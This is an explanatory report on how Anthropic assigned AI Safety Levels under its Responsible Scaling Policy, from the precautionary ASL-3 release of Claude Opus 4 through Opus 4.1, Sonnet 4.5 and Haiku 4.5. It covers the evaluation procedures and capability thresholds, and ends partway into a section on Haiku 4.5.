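# AI Safety Level 3 as the standing baseline for Anthropic's frontier models after Claude Opus 4

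## How Anthropic assigns a safety level, and the provisional step of May 2025

Anthropic is an American AI company that develops Claude, a family of large language models. These programs learn from large amounts of text to write, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. In 2025 Anthropic sold Claude in three sizes. Haiku is the smallest and cheapest, Sonnet is in the middle, and Opus is the largest and usually the most capable. The number in a model's name is its generation, so Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 belong to the same generation.

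Since September 2023, Anthropic has tied its releases to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which voluntarily links a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it requires. Anthropic promises not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards keep the risk at an acceptable level. The policy groups these safeguards into graded AI Safety Level (ASL) Standards. According to Anthropic, it had released every Claude model before May 2025 under ASL-2. On 22 May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, although it had not established that the model needed that level. It released the larger Claude models of the following months under ASL-3 as well.

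Anthropic's public log of the policy lists version 1.0 (September 2023), version 2.0 (October 2024) and version 2.1 (March 2025). Version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Opus 4 came out, and governed new releases until version 3.0 replaced it on 24 February 2026.

Each ASL Standard has a deployment part, which guards against misuse of the models Anthropic serves, and a security part, which guards against theft of a model's weights. The weights are the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model, and anyone who had them could run it without safeguards. Anthropic also used "ASL" as a label for models until October 2024. "Released under ASL-3" now describes the safeguards Anthropic applied to a model, and does not by itself mean that the model is dangerous enough to need them.

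### What ASL-2 and ASL-3 contain

ASL-2 is the baseline. Its deployment rules require Anthropic to publish a model card for each significant new model, enforce a usage policy, train its models to refuse harmful requests, detect misuse automatically, and pay outsiders who report universal jailbreaks. (A jailbreak is a prompting trick that gets a model past its refusals, and a universal one works reliably across a field of questions.) Its security rules aim to stop most opportunistic attackers through the measures any careful technology firm would take, which are supplier reviews, office access logs, staff training, and segmented systems.

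ASL-3 adds protection against more determined people. Its deployment half calls for safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question", which for Opus 4 meant help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these safeguards. The main addition is a set of Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models that read prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow class of dangerous content. At launch they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also uses slower monitors that search past traffic for jailbreaks, runs a bounty programme, has outside firms watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and has a process for retraining the classifiers within days or weeks of a new attack. Vetted organisations can get exemptions from some of the blocks. Anthropic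 aimed the safeguards at long exchanges rather than single facts such as the chemical formula of sarin, which a model can give out without breaching the standard. The biosecurity experts it consulted thought that a model would add to the danger mostly through repeated help over a long period.

The evidence that these defences work is decent but indirect. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons past an earlier set of classifiers. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, four managed all eight, taking about 50 hours on average. The classifiers for Opus 4 were smaller and tuned to flag fewer innocent requests, so Anthropic warned that they might be weaker. It also interpreted the standard as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely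 paths to harm, but not strong assurance against unlikely ones. The effect on ordinary refusals was correspondingly small. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 reports that ASL-3 safeguards raised the share of plainly forbidden requests that Opus 4 handled harmlessly from 98.43% to 98.76%, although they blocked every harmful answer in biology.

Anthropic counted more than 100 security controls. An employee who wants access to model weights needs a second person's approval, and company computers run only software on an approved list. Limits on outgoing network traffic exploit the size of the weights, so that copying them out should take long enough for someone to notice. The attackers ASL-3 must withstand include criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and employees without access to the systems that handle the weights. The standard does not cover states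 that single out Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with comparable means, or insiders who already have access to those systems or can ask for it. Excluding those insiders was the only change in version 2.2. Anthropic argued that the threat behind ASL-3 involves large numbers of people reaching an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than a theft to cause this. The argument is reasonable for weapons threats of that type, but the company narrowed the standard eight days before it first had to meet it.

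### The three thresholds

Anthropic sets capability thresholds in advance. Each is a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards than the existing ones. Three of them matter for the 2025 releases.

| Threshold | The ability in question | Safeguards under version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly helping people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain and deploy CBRN weapons | ASL-3, both halves |
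| CBRN-4 | Substantially advancing the CBRN weapons development of a moderately resourced state that has expert teams | Anthropic expected ASL-4, both halves, but had not yet specified it |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, plus a written case that Anthropic has contained the risks from a model with misaligned goals |

The definition of CBRN-3 depends heavily on the word "significantly", and Anthropic admits that it is unsure exactly where to draw the line. It keeps a confidential list of specific weapons-related abilities that would prompt stronger measures. Its published comparison is between what an attacker with funding, up to a year of time and no special expertise could achieve with full access to the model and what the same attacker could achieve with the online resources of 2023. Because the 2023 baseline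 is fixed, a Claude model does not fall back below the line if other companies' models become just as helpful.

Under the working definition, a model reaches CBRN-4 when its help brings a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to what a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team can do. Version 3 of the policy later replaced the two CBRN thresholds with two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2.

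A threshold's number does not always match the safety level it requires. CBRN-3 requires ASL-3, and Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4, but AI R&D-4 requires only the security half of ASL-3 and the written case. Anthropic nonetheless calls AI R&D-4 "ASL-4 autonomy" in the system card. AI R&D-5 covers a model that could speed up AI progress so much that the effective scale of training grew roughly a thousandfold in a single year. Version 2.2 set no threshold for cyberattacks, which Anthropic listed as a capability to keep under study.

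### From a new model to a decision

The procedure starts with a preliminary assessment, in which Anthropic checks whether a new or existing model is "notably more capable" than the last model that went through the full set of tests. A model meets this standard if automated tests in risk-relevant fields show a gain worth at least four times the effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other techniques for drawing out ability have accumulated. A fourfold gain in effective compute means that the model has improved as much as the older one would have with four times the training computation, whether the gain comes from better algorithms or more computation. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, can also order a full assessment at their discretion. If none of these conditions applies, Anthropic does not have to test further.

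Anthropic compares each new model with the last one that had the full tests, which need not be the last one released, so small gains add up. Two successive releases that each double effective compute amount to a fourfold increase, and the second would trigger full testing. These measurements are imprecise. Anthropic calls the tracking of effective compute an open research question, and it has no metric for fine-tuning gains, so it counts them by elapsed time. Until October 2024 the interval was three months. Anthropic lengthened it after finding that the short cycle pushed its teams to test frequently instead of developing better tests.

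A model that trips the screen gets the comprehensive assessment. Here Anthropic has to show that the model is unlikely to reach any threshold, barring surprising advances in what a moderately resourced group could do to improve it after training. It needs to make four separate showings:

1. It has mapped the likeliest and gravest ways in which people could do harm with the model, and has left no substantial threat untested.
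2. Its tests give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and low scores come from the model and not from a badly designed test.
3. Its researchers, with the resources of a realistic attacker, cannot get sufficiently useful results out of the model. An attacker might jailbreak the model or steal its weights, so they test versions without the training that makes it refuse.
4. It has made informal forecasts of how far the results will improve before the next round of full tests.

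Anthropic aims to finish all this within about a month.

To assess Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic tested several snapshots of each model from different points in training, some with their safety training removed. It passed along the scores of every snapshot, on the cautious view that a capability found in any of them should count. Most of its tests are rule-out tests, in which a low score shows that a model is below a threshold but a high score proves little. Rule-in tests, which can show that a model has crossed a threshold, set a higher bar and usually need human participants, so they are slower and harder to run. For two long virology tasks, Anthropic set cutoffs of both kinds. It would rule a model out below 50%, rule it in above 80%, and evaluate further if the score fell in between. Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635, between the cutoffs on both tasks. Anthropic still ruled it out, because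 it bases a rule-out on the whole body of evidence and one unclear score does not settle the matter.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team then writes up the findings, and a second team, Alignment Stress Testing, criticises them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the capability decision and share it with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. If they find the model sufficiently below the thresholds, it stays at ASL-2. If they cannot show this, Anthropic commits to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

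That rule requires Anthropic to show that a model is safe enough for ASL-2, so doubt leads to ASL-3 just as a positive finding would. It dates from October 2024, when Anthropic replaced the fixed tests in its policy with a reasoned case that a model is far enough from a threshold. In a footnote, the company allows for "a substantial period" in which models are not demonstrably close to a threshold, but it cannot rule out the risk to its own satisfaction and so applies the stronger safeguards. A model can therefore be under ASL-3 either because it has crossed a threshold or because Anthropic cannot show that it hasn't, and from outside the safeguards look the same in both cases.

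Once Anthropic decides that a model needs ASL-3, it puts the ASL-3 safeguards in place and writes a report to show that they meet the standard. If it cannot do so immediately, it may use interim measures that give the same assurance. If it cannot do that either, it would have to withdraw the model or, if security is inadequate, delete the weights. Meanwhile, it runs the follow-up assessment, which applies the same tests to the next thresholds up, to confirm that the model does not need ASL-4.

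This second check had a weak point in 2025. Anthropic had not yet specified the ASL-4 safeguards, and in version 2.1 it had dropped an earlier commitment to define the evaluations for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. Its stated reason was that thresholds do not come naturally in discrete levels, and it promised to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This may well be more sensible than the old commitment, but it meant that a finding of "not ASL-4" rested on a model's distance from two or three described abilities, with no safeguards yet specified for a model that reached them.

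### Whether safeguards can come down again

Version 2.2 contains detailed steps for raising safeguards but no express procedure for lowering them. The capability decision provides only for *continuing* at ASL-2. Anthropic must re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year, but that review covers whether they are still adequate, not whether the model needs them.

Anthropic's rules implicitly allow it to move a model from ASL-3 back to ASL-2. Anthropic may deploy or store a model under ASL-2 if the model's capabilities are far enough from the thresholds, whatever standard applied to it before. Preliminary assessments cover existing models as well as new ones, so Anthropic could retest an ASL-3 model and return it to ASL-2 if it could now show that the model is far enough from the thresholds, having failed to show this the first time.

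A rule-out does not get easier to justify with time, however, because techniques for drawing out a model's abilities keep improving while the point of comparison stays fixed at 2023. A model that missed its rule-out would need better evidence to get one later, such as a trial showing that it helped novices less than Anthropic had feared.

Under another footnote, if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower the safeguards that a threshold requires. The reasoning is that its own models would then add little to the danger. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the United States government to act. This would relax the standard itself and would not affect whether a particular model had crossed a threshold.

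### The decision of 22 May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, the previous model, under ASL-2 in February 2025. It judged the model far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold, but saw some improvement on proxy tasks for making biological weapons and warned that models in the near future might need stronger safeguards. After that launch, Anthropic decided to apply the ASL-3 protections to its next most advanced model whether or not tests had shown a need for them. It wanted the safeguards ready before they were required, and it expected the first version to need debugging. It also ran a bounty programme in which outside testers tried to defeat the new classifiers while they guarded Sonnet 3.7.

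Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 (the date given in Google Cloud's *Claude Opus 4*) without having determined whether the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. Opus 4 had done clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tasks for CBRN weapons, and some of the outside experts who probed it thought it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. The results of a small trial with human participants were close enough to the threshold that Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed it. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an outside journalist's account, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told TIME that in internal tests Opus 4 had been more effective than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons. Anthropic called its use of ASL-3 a "precautionary, provisional action" and explained that the closer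 a model comes to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine which side it is on.

Anthropic gave two slightly inconsistent reasons for applying ASL-3. It wrote that the RSP allows it to "err on the side of caution" and use a higher standard than it is sure a model needs, which makes the decision a choice. In the same announcement, it wrote that it must apply the higher standard if it has not yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold, which makes the decision an obligation. The difference matters because a company can withdraw a voluntary safeguard, but under the rule it must first show that the model is far enough below the threshold. The second reason fits the policy better. Anthropic had run the tests and could not make that showing, so from then on the rule applied regardless of its earlier plans. Those plans explain why the safeguards were ready on release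 day.

Sonnet 4 came out on the same day and stayed at ASL-2. Anthropic treated the two models differently because Opus 4 did substantially better on virus-acquisition tasks, concerned expert testers more, and handled tools and long workflows better, while Sonnet 4 improved only modestly on Sonnet 3.7. In early results from the human trial, novices also gained less from Sonnet 4 than from Opus 4.

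Anthropic also had to rule out ASL-4 for Opus 4, and did so with some confidence. For CBRN-4, it relied partly on a specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity, who spent two days trying to get help with designing new weapons and found Opus 4 about as capable as Sonnet 3.7. It also relied on questions that require unusual biological knowledge, where Opus 4 scored 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.41, a difference within the margin of error. All the models fell clearly short of concern on four of six computational biology tasks, though a few leaked answers made some of the results harder to interpret. For AI R&D-4, every Anthropic researcher surveyed agreed that Opus 4 could not do an entry-level researcher's job by itself. The model also solved an average of 16.6 of 42 hard software problems, below the company's threshold of half.

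None of these results is strong evidence alone. The expert evidence comes from one person, and Anthropic treats the biology questions as a weak signal, partly because nobody had yet measured how well human specialists do on them. Together, the results point to a model some way short of the higher thresholds. The uncertainty in May 2025 was about CBRN-3.

### The finding that never came

Anthropic said it would continue evaluating Opus 4's CBRN capabilities. If it concluded that the model had not surpassed the threshold, it wrote, "we may remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections". In its longer report on the activation, Anthropic said it might return to operating under ASL-2.

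The phrase "has not surpassed" is looser than the policy. Under version 2.2, a model belongs at ASL-2 when it is *sufficiently below* a threshold, with headroom for later improvement, whereas "has not surpassed" would include a model just short of it. The clause also does not commit Anthropic to reaching a finding by a set date or to publishing one, and even a favourable result would only have permitted a change.

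Anthropic seems never to have published a final finding on whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3. It amended the system card in July and September 2025, but only to add a footnote, fix formatting and correct some figures on coding tests. Its log of RSP updates, which runs to 26 May 2026, has no entry on the question, though Anthropic does sometimes record such determinations there. In February 2026, for example, it used the log to state that a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed AI R&D-4. That month it also replaced the policy under which the Opus 4 question arose.

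Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 14 April 2026 as the date of the retirement notice for Opus 4 and 15 June 2026 as the date of its withdrawal from the company's own platforms. Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had ruled out as needing ASL-3 safeguards, was withdrawn the same day. Anthropic says it generally retires models to free capacity for new ones, and the notice does not mention capability thresholds. The company has committed to preserving the weights of retired models for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again someday. If it does so with Opus 4, it will have to choose safeguards for the model after leaving open whether it needed ASL-3.

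## August and September 2025: Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 take the same level

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, both under ASL-3. It ran no trial with human participants for either model and chose their level largely by comparing them with Opus 4. Opus 4 was itself under ASL-3 only because Anthropic could not show that it belonged at ASL-2, and that question was still open when the two newer models came out.

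### Opus 4.1, a release that needed no new tests

Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) presents Opus 4.1 as an incremental update with somewhat better reasoning and instruction-following. Anthropic put the model under ASL-3 as a precaution and referred readers to the May system card for the reasons. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.1 was not "notably more capable" than Opus 4. The model met neither of the policy's two triggers for full testing, so Anthropic could have released it without any new tests for dangerous capabilities.

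Anthropic still ran a set of automated tests, which it called voluntary. It said they were meant to track how capabilities were progressing and to check its safety assumptions. The main assumption was that Opus 4.1 was only a small step up. Anthropic had good reason to check this, because its case for skipping the full assessment depended on it.

The tests of Opus 4.1 focused mainly on ASL-4. The model was going to have the ASL-3 safeguards whatever it scored, so a high score on a CBRN-3 test would have changed nothing. A jump on a CBRN-4 or AI R&D-4 test would have mattered a great deal because Anthropic had not yet specified the ASL-4 safeguards. Anthropic also gave low priority to saturated tests, on which models already score too high for the results to distinguish them.

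The testing programme was much smaller than the one in May. Anthropic held no trials with human participants and no sessions in which experts probe the model. It skipped the survey of its own researchers and the second of its two suites of AI research tasks. It also arranged no new pre-release testing with government partners, arguing that the outside assessments of Opus 4 were still relevant. Relying on those assessments is reasonable if Opus 4.1 is nearly the same model as Opus 4, and Anthropic had to use the automated scores to show that it was.

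| Test | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Creative biology (questions that need unusual biological knowledge) | 0.48 ± 0.09 | 0.47 ± 0.09 |
| Long-form virology, task 1 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| SWE-bench Verified, hard problems (real bugs in Python software) | 18.4 of 42 | 16.6 of 42 |
| Speeding up a small piece of heavily used code, best run | 58× | 73× |
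| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 2.8× | 3.0× |

Opus 4.1 gained a little on some tests and lost a little on others. It solved 18.4 software problems, short of the 21 needed to reach the cutoff of half, and sped up training 2.8-fold, less than the fourfold improvement an expert achieved. It improved slightly on two of six computational biology tasks, and four of the six stayed below the level at which Anthropic would worry about ASL-4. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, attributed most of the differences to measurement error and random fluctuation, and thought it very clear that the model did not need ASL-4.

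In the same review, thezvi was less comfortable with the rule that had made the tests optional, and found its "notably more capable" criteria "a little loose" after seeing them in practice. Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, had reported that Opus 4.1 improved on Opus 4 by about as much as Sonnet 4 had improved on Sonnet 3.7. Windsurf used its own benchmark of junior developers' work, which is unrelated to weapons, but the result suggests that a model can improve a good deal in daily use without meeting those criteria.

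A month later, in the system card for Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.1 had scored lower on the second virology task because the company had not tested a "helpful-only" version, one without refusal training. The drop from 0.72 to 0.67 therefore probably reflects refusals and is weak evidence that Opus 4.1 knew less virology. Anthropic broke no rule, since only a comprehensive assessment has to use such versions, but the result shows that a voluntary check can establish much less than a comprehensive one.

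### Sonnet 4.5, the first mid-sized model at ASL-3

Anthropic had kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 in May, so Sonnet 4.5 was the first mid-sized Claude model to get ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* called it the company's most capable model and the best coding model in the world. Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.4% on OSWorld, a test of carrying out tasks on a computer, up from 42.2% for Sonnet 4 four months earlier. Experts in finance, law, medicine and science found its knowledge and reasoning "dramatically better" than older models', including Opus 4.1's.

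In the system card, Anthropic reported that this model was not "notably more capable" either. The two descriptions can both be true because the policy's test covers only the risky fields, and a model can improve a lot at spreadsheets and legal briefs while improving slowly at virology. The other trigger, the passing of six months since the May assessments, was still weeks away. Anthropic printed the definition beside its finding but left out the effective-compute estimate that supported the finding. Outside readers can see that the model improved a lot, but they have to trust the company that the gain in the risky fields was less than fourfold.

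Anthropic again relied on automated tests, this time for both the ASL-3 and the ASL-4 thresholds. It ran no uplift trials, in which people with the model's help compete against people without it, and no outside experts probed Sonnet 4.5 for weapons knowledge. Anthropic had expected the model to be strong and had prepared the ASL-3 safeguards before the release. It said Sonnet 4.5 needed the same protection as Opus 4.1 because it outperformed that model on many evaluations.

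The change had a modest effect on users. Sonnet 4.5 had the classifiers that watch for weapons-related content, which sometimes block innocent requests. When that happened, users could continue the conversation with Sonnet 4, which Anthropic described as posing a lower CBRN risk. The company had halved the rate of false alarms since May and had cut it tenfold since it first described the classifiers. Fewer false alarms make the precaution less disruptive to extend to the next model, and they weaken the commercial reason to find out whether that model needs it.

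### What the biology tests found

The CBRN decision for Sonnet 4.5 was in practice a decision about biology. Anthropic runs no internal evaluations of chemical risks under the policy because it prioritizes biological risks. For nuclear and radiological risks, it relies on the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the United States Department of Energy, and does not publish the results. The first five rows of the table list the biology tests relevant to ASL-3, and the last two list those relevant to ASL-4.

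| Test | Threshold | Sonnet 4.5 | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, task 1 | Below 50% rules out ASL-3, above 80% rules it in | 0.89 | Opus 4.1: 0.85 |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | Same as task 1 | 0.88 | Opus 4: 0.75 |
| Virology questions with images | 22.1%, the average of human experts | 39.7% | Opus 4.1: 42.9%; Opus 4: 41.1% |
| Laboratory skills (four parts of a public benchmark, LAB-Bench) | Human level on all four parts | Reached on three | Opus 4.1: similar |
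| Evading the screening of DNA orders | A complete, workable design for at least one pathogen that gets past several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |
| Creative biology | None; a score level with earlier models is weak evidence against ASL-4 | 0.48 | Opus 4.1: 0.48; Opus 4: 0.45 |
| Computational biology (six tasks) | An average below a lower bound that outside partners helped to set counts against ASL-4 | Clearly below on three of six | Opus 4.1: below on four of six |

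The two virology tasks matter most for ASL-3 because they test whether a model can complete realistic chains of steps towards acquiring a virus. Sonnet 4.5 scored above 80% on both, which puts it in the rule-in zone under Anthropic's scheme. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 had passed 80% only on the first. The scoring gives the model five attempts, and passing a rule-in test is not conclusive by itself. But Anthropic reported the two results in the card as new highs and did not discuss the rule-in mark. It had also left out a trial with people, which might have provided evidence that outweighed these results.

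The other ASL-3 tests added little. All three models had already outscored the human experts on the virology questions with images, so the test could no longer rule anything out, and Anthropic kept it mainly to compare models. Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly below both Opus models. On LAB-Bench, it missed the threshold on one of the four parts, but Anthropic gave it no search or bioinformatics tools for that run. On the screening test, it could design DNA that would assemble or DNA that got past the screen, but not DNA that did both.

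Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4.5 remained "well below" its ASL-4 rule-out thresholds in computational biology, which is generous, though "below" is fair. Its criterion for a rule-out was an average score under the *lower* bound on each task. For two of the six tasks, it reported that some attempts exceeded the lower bound and that the averages stayed below the *upper* bound, an easier standard. Some high scores probably came from data leakage, where a model finds the answer in the published literature instead of working it out. Even so, the number of tasks with a clear rule-out had fallen from four to three, and Anthropic saw the model trending towards being able to help speed up pathogen design work.

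Anthropic had no passing score for the creative biology test. SecureBio, the biosecurity group that wrote the questions, expected human experts to get about 10%, and every recent Claude model does far better than that. Anthropic therefore asked only whether Sonnet 4.5 scored much higher than its predecessors. It warned that such comparisons can have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which gradual changes hide when a model crosses an important line, and it did not treat the result as a strong rule-out.

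### The AI research tests

Some tests for AI R&D-4 were also becoming outdated. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 sped up the training of a small language model 5.5 times on average, making it the first Claude model to beat the expert mark of 4 times. On the hardest version of the task of speeding up code, its best run achieved a 108-fold speedup, also passing the threshold for the first time. Anthropic concluded that a few tasks in its first research suite were saturated and could no longer rule anything out.

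Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.514 and Opus 4.1 scored 0.507 on the second suite, which uses scaled-down versions of Anthropic's own research projects. Both scores were below the cutoff of 0.6. None of the seven researchers surveyed thought Sonnet 4.5 could completely automate a junior researcher's work. Six estimated how much it raised their productivity, with answers from 15% to about 100%. Four of the seven credited most of the gain to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, rather than to the difference between Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5.

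On the hard SWE-bench Verified problems, Sonnet 4.5 solved 20.4 of 45, just short of the 22.5 needed to reach the cutoff. (Anthropic had used 42 problems for earlier models.) The cutoff is meant to detect whether a model can do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, a checkpoint that comes before AI R&D-4. Anthropic wrote that its models had arguably reached that checkpoint anyway, and that it had accordingly met the ASL-3 Security Standard.

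thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, accepted that the model was clearly not at ASL-4. The review added that several of the scores meant to rule out ASL-4 were starting to creep into range, and that Anthropic seemed to give too little weight to the possibility of reaching that level within months.

### "Requires" and "provisional"

The system card contains two statements about Sonnet 4.5's level that seem to conflict. In the conclusions, Anthropic wrote that the model outperformed Opus 4.1 and "therefore requires deployment under ASL-3 protections". A few lines later, it wrote that it had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold that calls for those protections, but could not clearly rule out the risks and was applying the protections as a "precautionary, provisional action".

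The statements are consistent if "requires" refers to what Anthropic must do rather than what the model can do. Anthropic applies ASL-3 to a model when it cannot rule out that the model needs it, much as a hospital may isolate a patient whose test result is pending. The requirement therefore does not establish what the model can do. thezvi read the card to mean that Anthropic could rule ASL-3 neither in nor out, so it would treat the model as ASL-3. On this reading, anyone who disagrees is disputing the policy rather than the tests.

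However, that rule does not fit Sonnet 4.5 exactly, because the policy applies it to models that have been through comprehensive testing, and Sonnet 4.5 had not. The policy also does not specify which safeguards a model below the "notably more capable" bar inherits. This omission made no difference for Opus 4.1, whose obvious predecessor was Opus 4. But the comprehensive assessment in May had left Opus 4 at ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 at ASL-2, so someone who wanted to save money could have argued that Sonnet 4.5 belonged at ASL-2 because it was the next Sonnet and was not notably more capable than the last model assessed.

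Anthropic took the cautious option, and the test scores justified it. Its policy has a similar rule for training. Until Anthropic has the ASL-3 Security Standard in place for a model that needs it, it promises not to train other models of "comparable or greater" capability, which includes any model with at least as much effective compute. That threshold is much lower than the fourfold increase that triggers new tests. A model can therefore be capable enough to share its predecessor's safeguards without being different enough to need its own assessment, as was the case for both Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5.

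The word "provisional" is harder to defend. When Anthropic used it in May, it promised to keep evaluating Opus 4. For Sonnet 4.5, it named no test that would settle whether the model needed ASL-3. It said that it had funded longer-term studies of how far laboratory skill and hands-on knowledge limit what people can do with a model's help, which may bear on the threshold in general. Four months after first taking this step, Anthropic was treating it as routine, and described the decision as following its "established protocols for precautionary ASL determinations".

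### How one model's level passes to the next

Both releases rest on the same reasoning. If Anthropic could not rule out that one model had crossed the threshold, it cannot rule this out for another that is at least as capable, unless it has new evidence that narrows the uncertainty.

The argument is valid if ruling a model out means judging the chance that it has crossed the threshold to be below some small limit. If B helps an attacker at least as much as A does, then B has crossed the threshold whenever A has, so the chance that B has crossed it is at least as high as the chance that A has. If A's chance is above the limit, B's is too.

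Suppose, for example, that a single scale measured how much a model helps a novice, and that the threshold were 50. (These numbers are invented, and Anthropic publishes no figures of this kind.) After testing model A, the company believes that A's true score is between 30 and 60, with every value equally likely. A third of that range is at 50 or above, so there is a 33% chance that A has crossed the threshold. If the company accepts at most a 5% chance, it cannot rule out that A has crossed, and A gets the stronger safeguards.

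Now the company builds model B. Automated tests suggest that B is better than A by between 0 and 10 points, again with every value equally likely, and the company has learned nothing new about A. The chance that B is over 50 is one in two, up from one in three for A. The company cannot rule out that B has crossed the threshold either, so it applies the same safeguards, and the official status of both models is "not determined". After a few more releases like this, the company would still be using that label when it ought to consider it very likely that the threshold has been crossed.

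New evidence can break the chain. Suppose the company runs a trial with people and finds that B's true value is between 35 and 45. B is then below the threshold, and so is A, since A helps no more than B. If the trial instead put B between 55 and 65, B would be above the threshold, but A might still be on either side. Because a favourable result for the stronger model also clears the weaker ones, one good trial on the latest model can be more useful than several on older ones. The automated tests that Anthropic ran in August and September could rank the models against each other, but they could do little to narrow the range of possible values.

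The argument depends on the claim that B is at least as capable as A, which can be wrong in several ways. The most important is that B may be better than A at one skill and worse at another. To continue the invented example, suppose that making a weapon takes both design skill and laboratory troubleshooting, and that the weaker of the two limits how far an attacker gets. Model A scores 60 on design and 55 on troubleshooting, while Model B scores 80 and 40. B has the higher average, but only A scores above the threshold of 50 on both skills. Someone who compared averages would keep B under safeguards that only A needs.

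Anthropic's own results are uneven in this way, though less dramatically. Sonnet 4.5 beat both Opus models on the virology tasks and the DNA screening test, but scored slightly below both on the virology questions with images and slightly below Opus 4.1 on the cloning part of LAB-Bench. The unevenness is sharper in Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. Anthropic (2026) reports that it predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than two larger and generally stronger Anthropic models, but struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences.

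Noise is another problem, because a company needs to know which model is ahead before it can use the argument. Anthropic tested Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 on the same task of speeding up code in two successive cards. In the August addendum, Opus 4 led with a best run of a 73-fold speedup against 58-fold, but in the September card Opus 4.1 led by 67 to 49. Their order also reversed on a task about training a simulated four-legged robot. These scores are the best of several runs, which vary a lot, and neither task concerns biology. But if the ranking of two models can reverse within weeks, a small lead on one test is very weak evidence of which is more capable.

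Saturated tests cause the opposite problem, because they can make different models look equal. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 both scored 0.98 on the sequence-design part of the first virology task. That is so close to the maximum that a much stronger model would have scored about the same. The tie therefore doesn't show whether Opus 4.1 is better than Opus 4 at this task, worse, or no different.

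These objections do not overturn the decision for Sonnet 4.5. The model did best on the tests closest to the real threat, and even without any comparison, scores of 0.89 and 0.88 on tasks with a rule-out limit of 50% would have made it very hard to argue for ASL-2. If Sonnet 4.5 was actually weaker than Opus 4 where it matters, the mistake did fairly little harm, since it led to some unnecessary blocking of biology questions.

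Errors are more serious when a developer uses a stronger model's results to conclude that a weaker model doesn't need stronger safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached the company's higher thresholds and that Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was weaker on most tests, had therefore not reached them either. This is the same reasoning as in the invented trial, where a result below the threshold for B cleared A. But here, if the weaker model had a hidden strength, it would be released with too little protection.

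Comparison is least reliable for the claim Anthropic most needed in August 2025, that Opus 4.1 did not need ASL-4. Opus 4 was well below the higher thresholds and Opus 4.1 was only slightly better, but it does not strictly follow that Opus 4.1 was below them too. In the invented example, suppose the higher threshold is 100. Model A is at most 60, so a successor at most 10 points better is also below the threshold. After four such releases, however, the top of the range reaches 100, although no single step looked large. Anthropic warned about this frog-boiling effect for creative biology, where it compares each model with its recent predecessors. Under its policy, Anthropic guards against the effect by comparing each model with the last one fully assessed, which in September 2025 still meant the May models.

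## October 2025: Claude Haiku 4.5 is released at the lower level

Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2 on 15 October 2025, weeks after putting Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3. The new model cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, a third of the price of Sonnet 4.5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts entry-level Claude Haiku 4.5 hybrid reasoning model* (2025). (Tokens are the short pieces of text by which developers are billed.) Anthropic said in *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* that it chose the lower level because the model posed "only limited risks" in the production of CBRN weapons.

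Anthropic said it had ruled out the need for ASL-3 with Haiku 4.5, a stronger claim than it had made about any of its larger models since May. It had said that it could not rule out this need with Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5.

### Why Anthropic asked a different question about a small model

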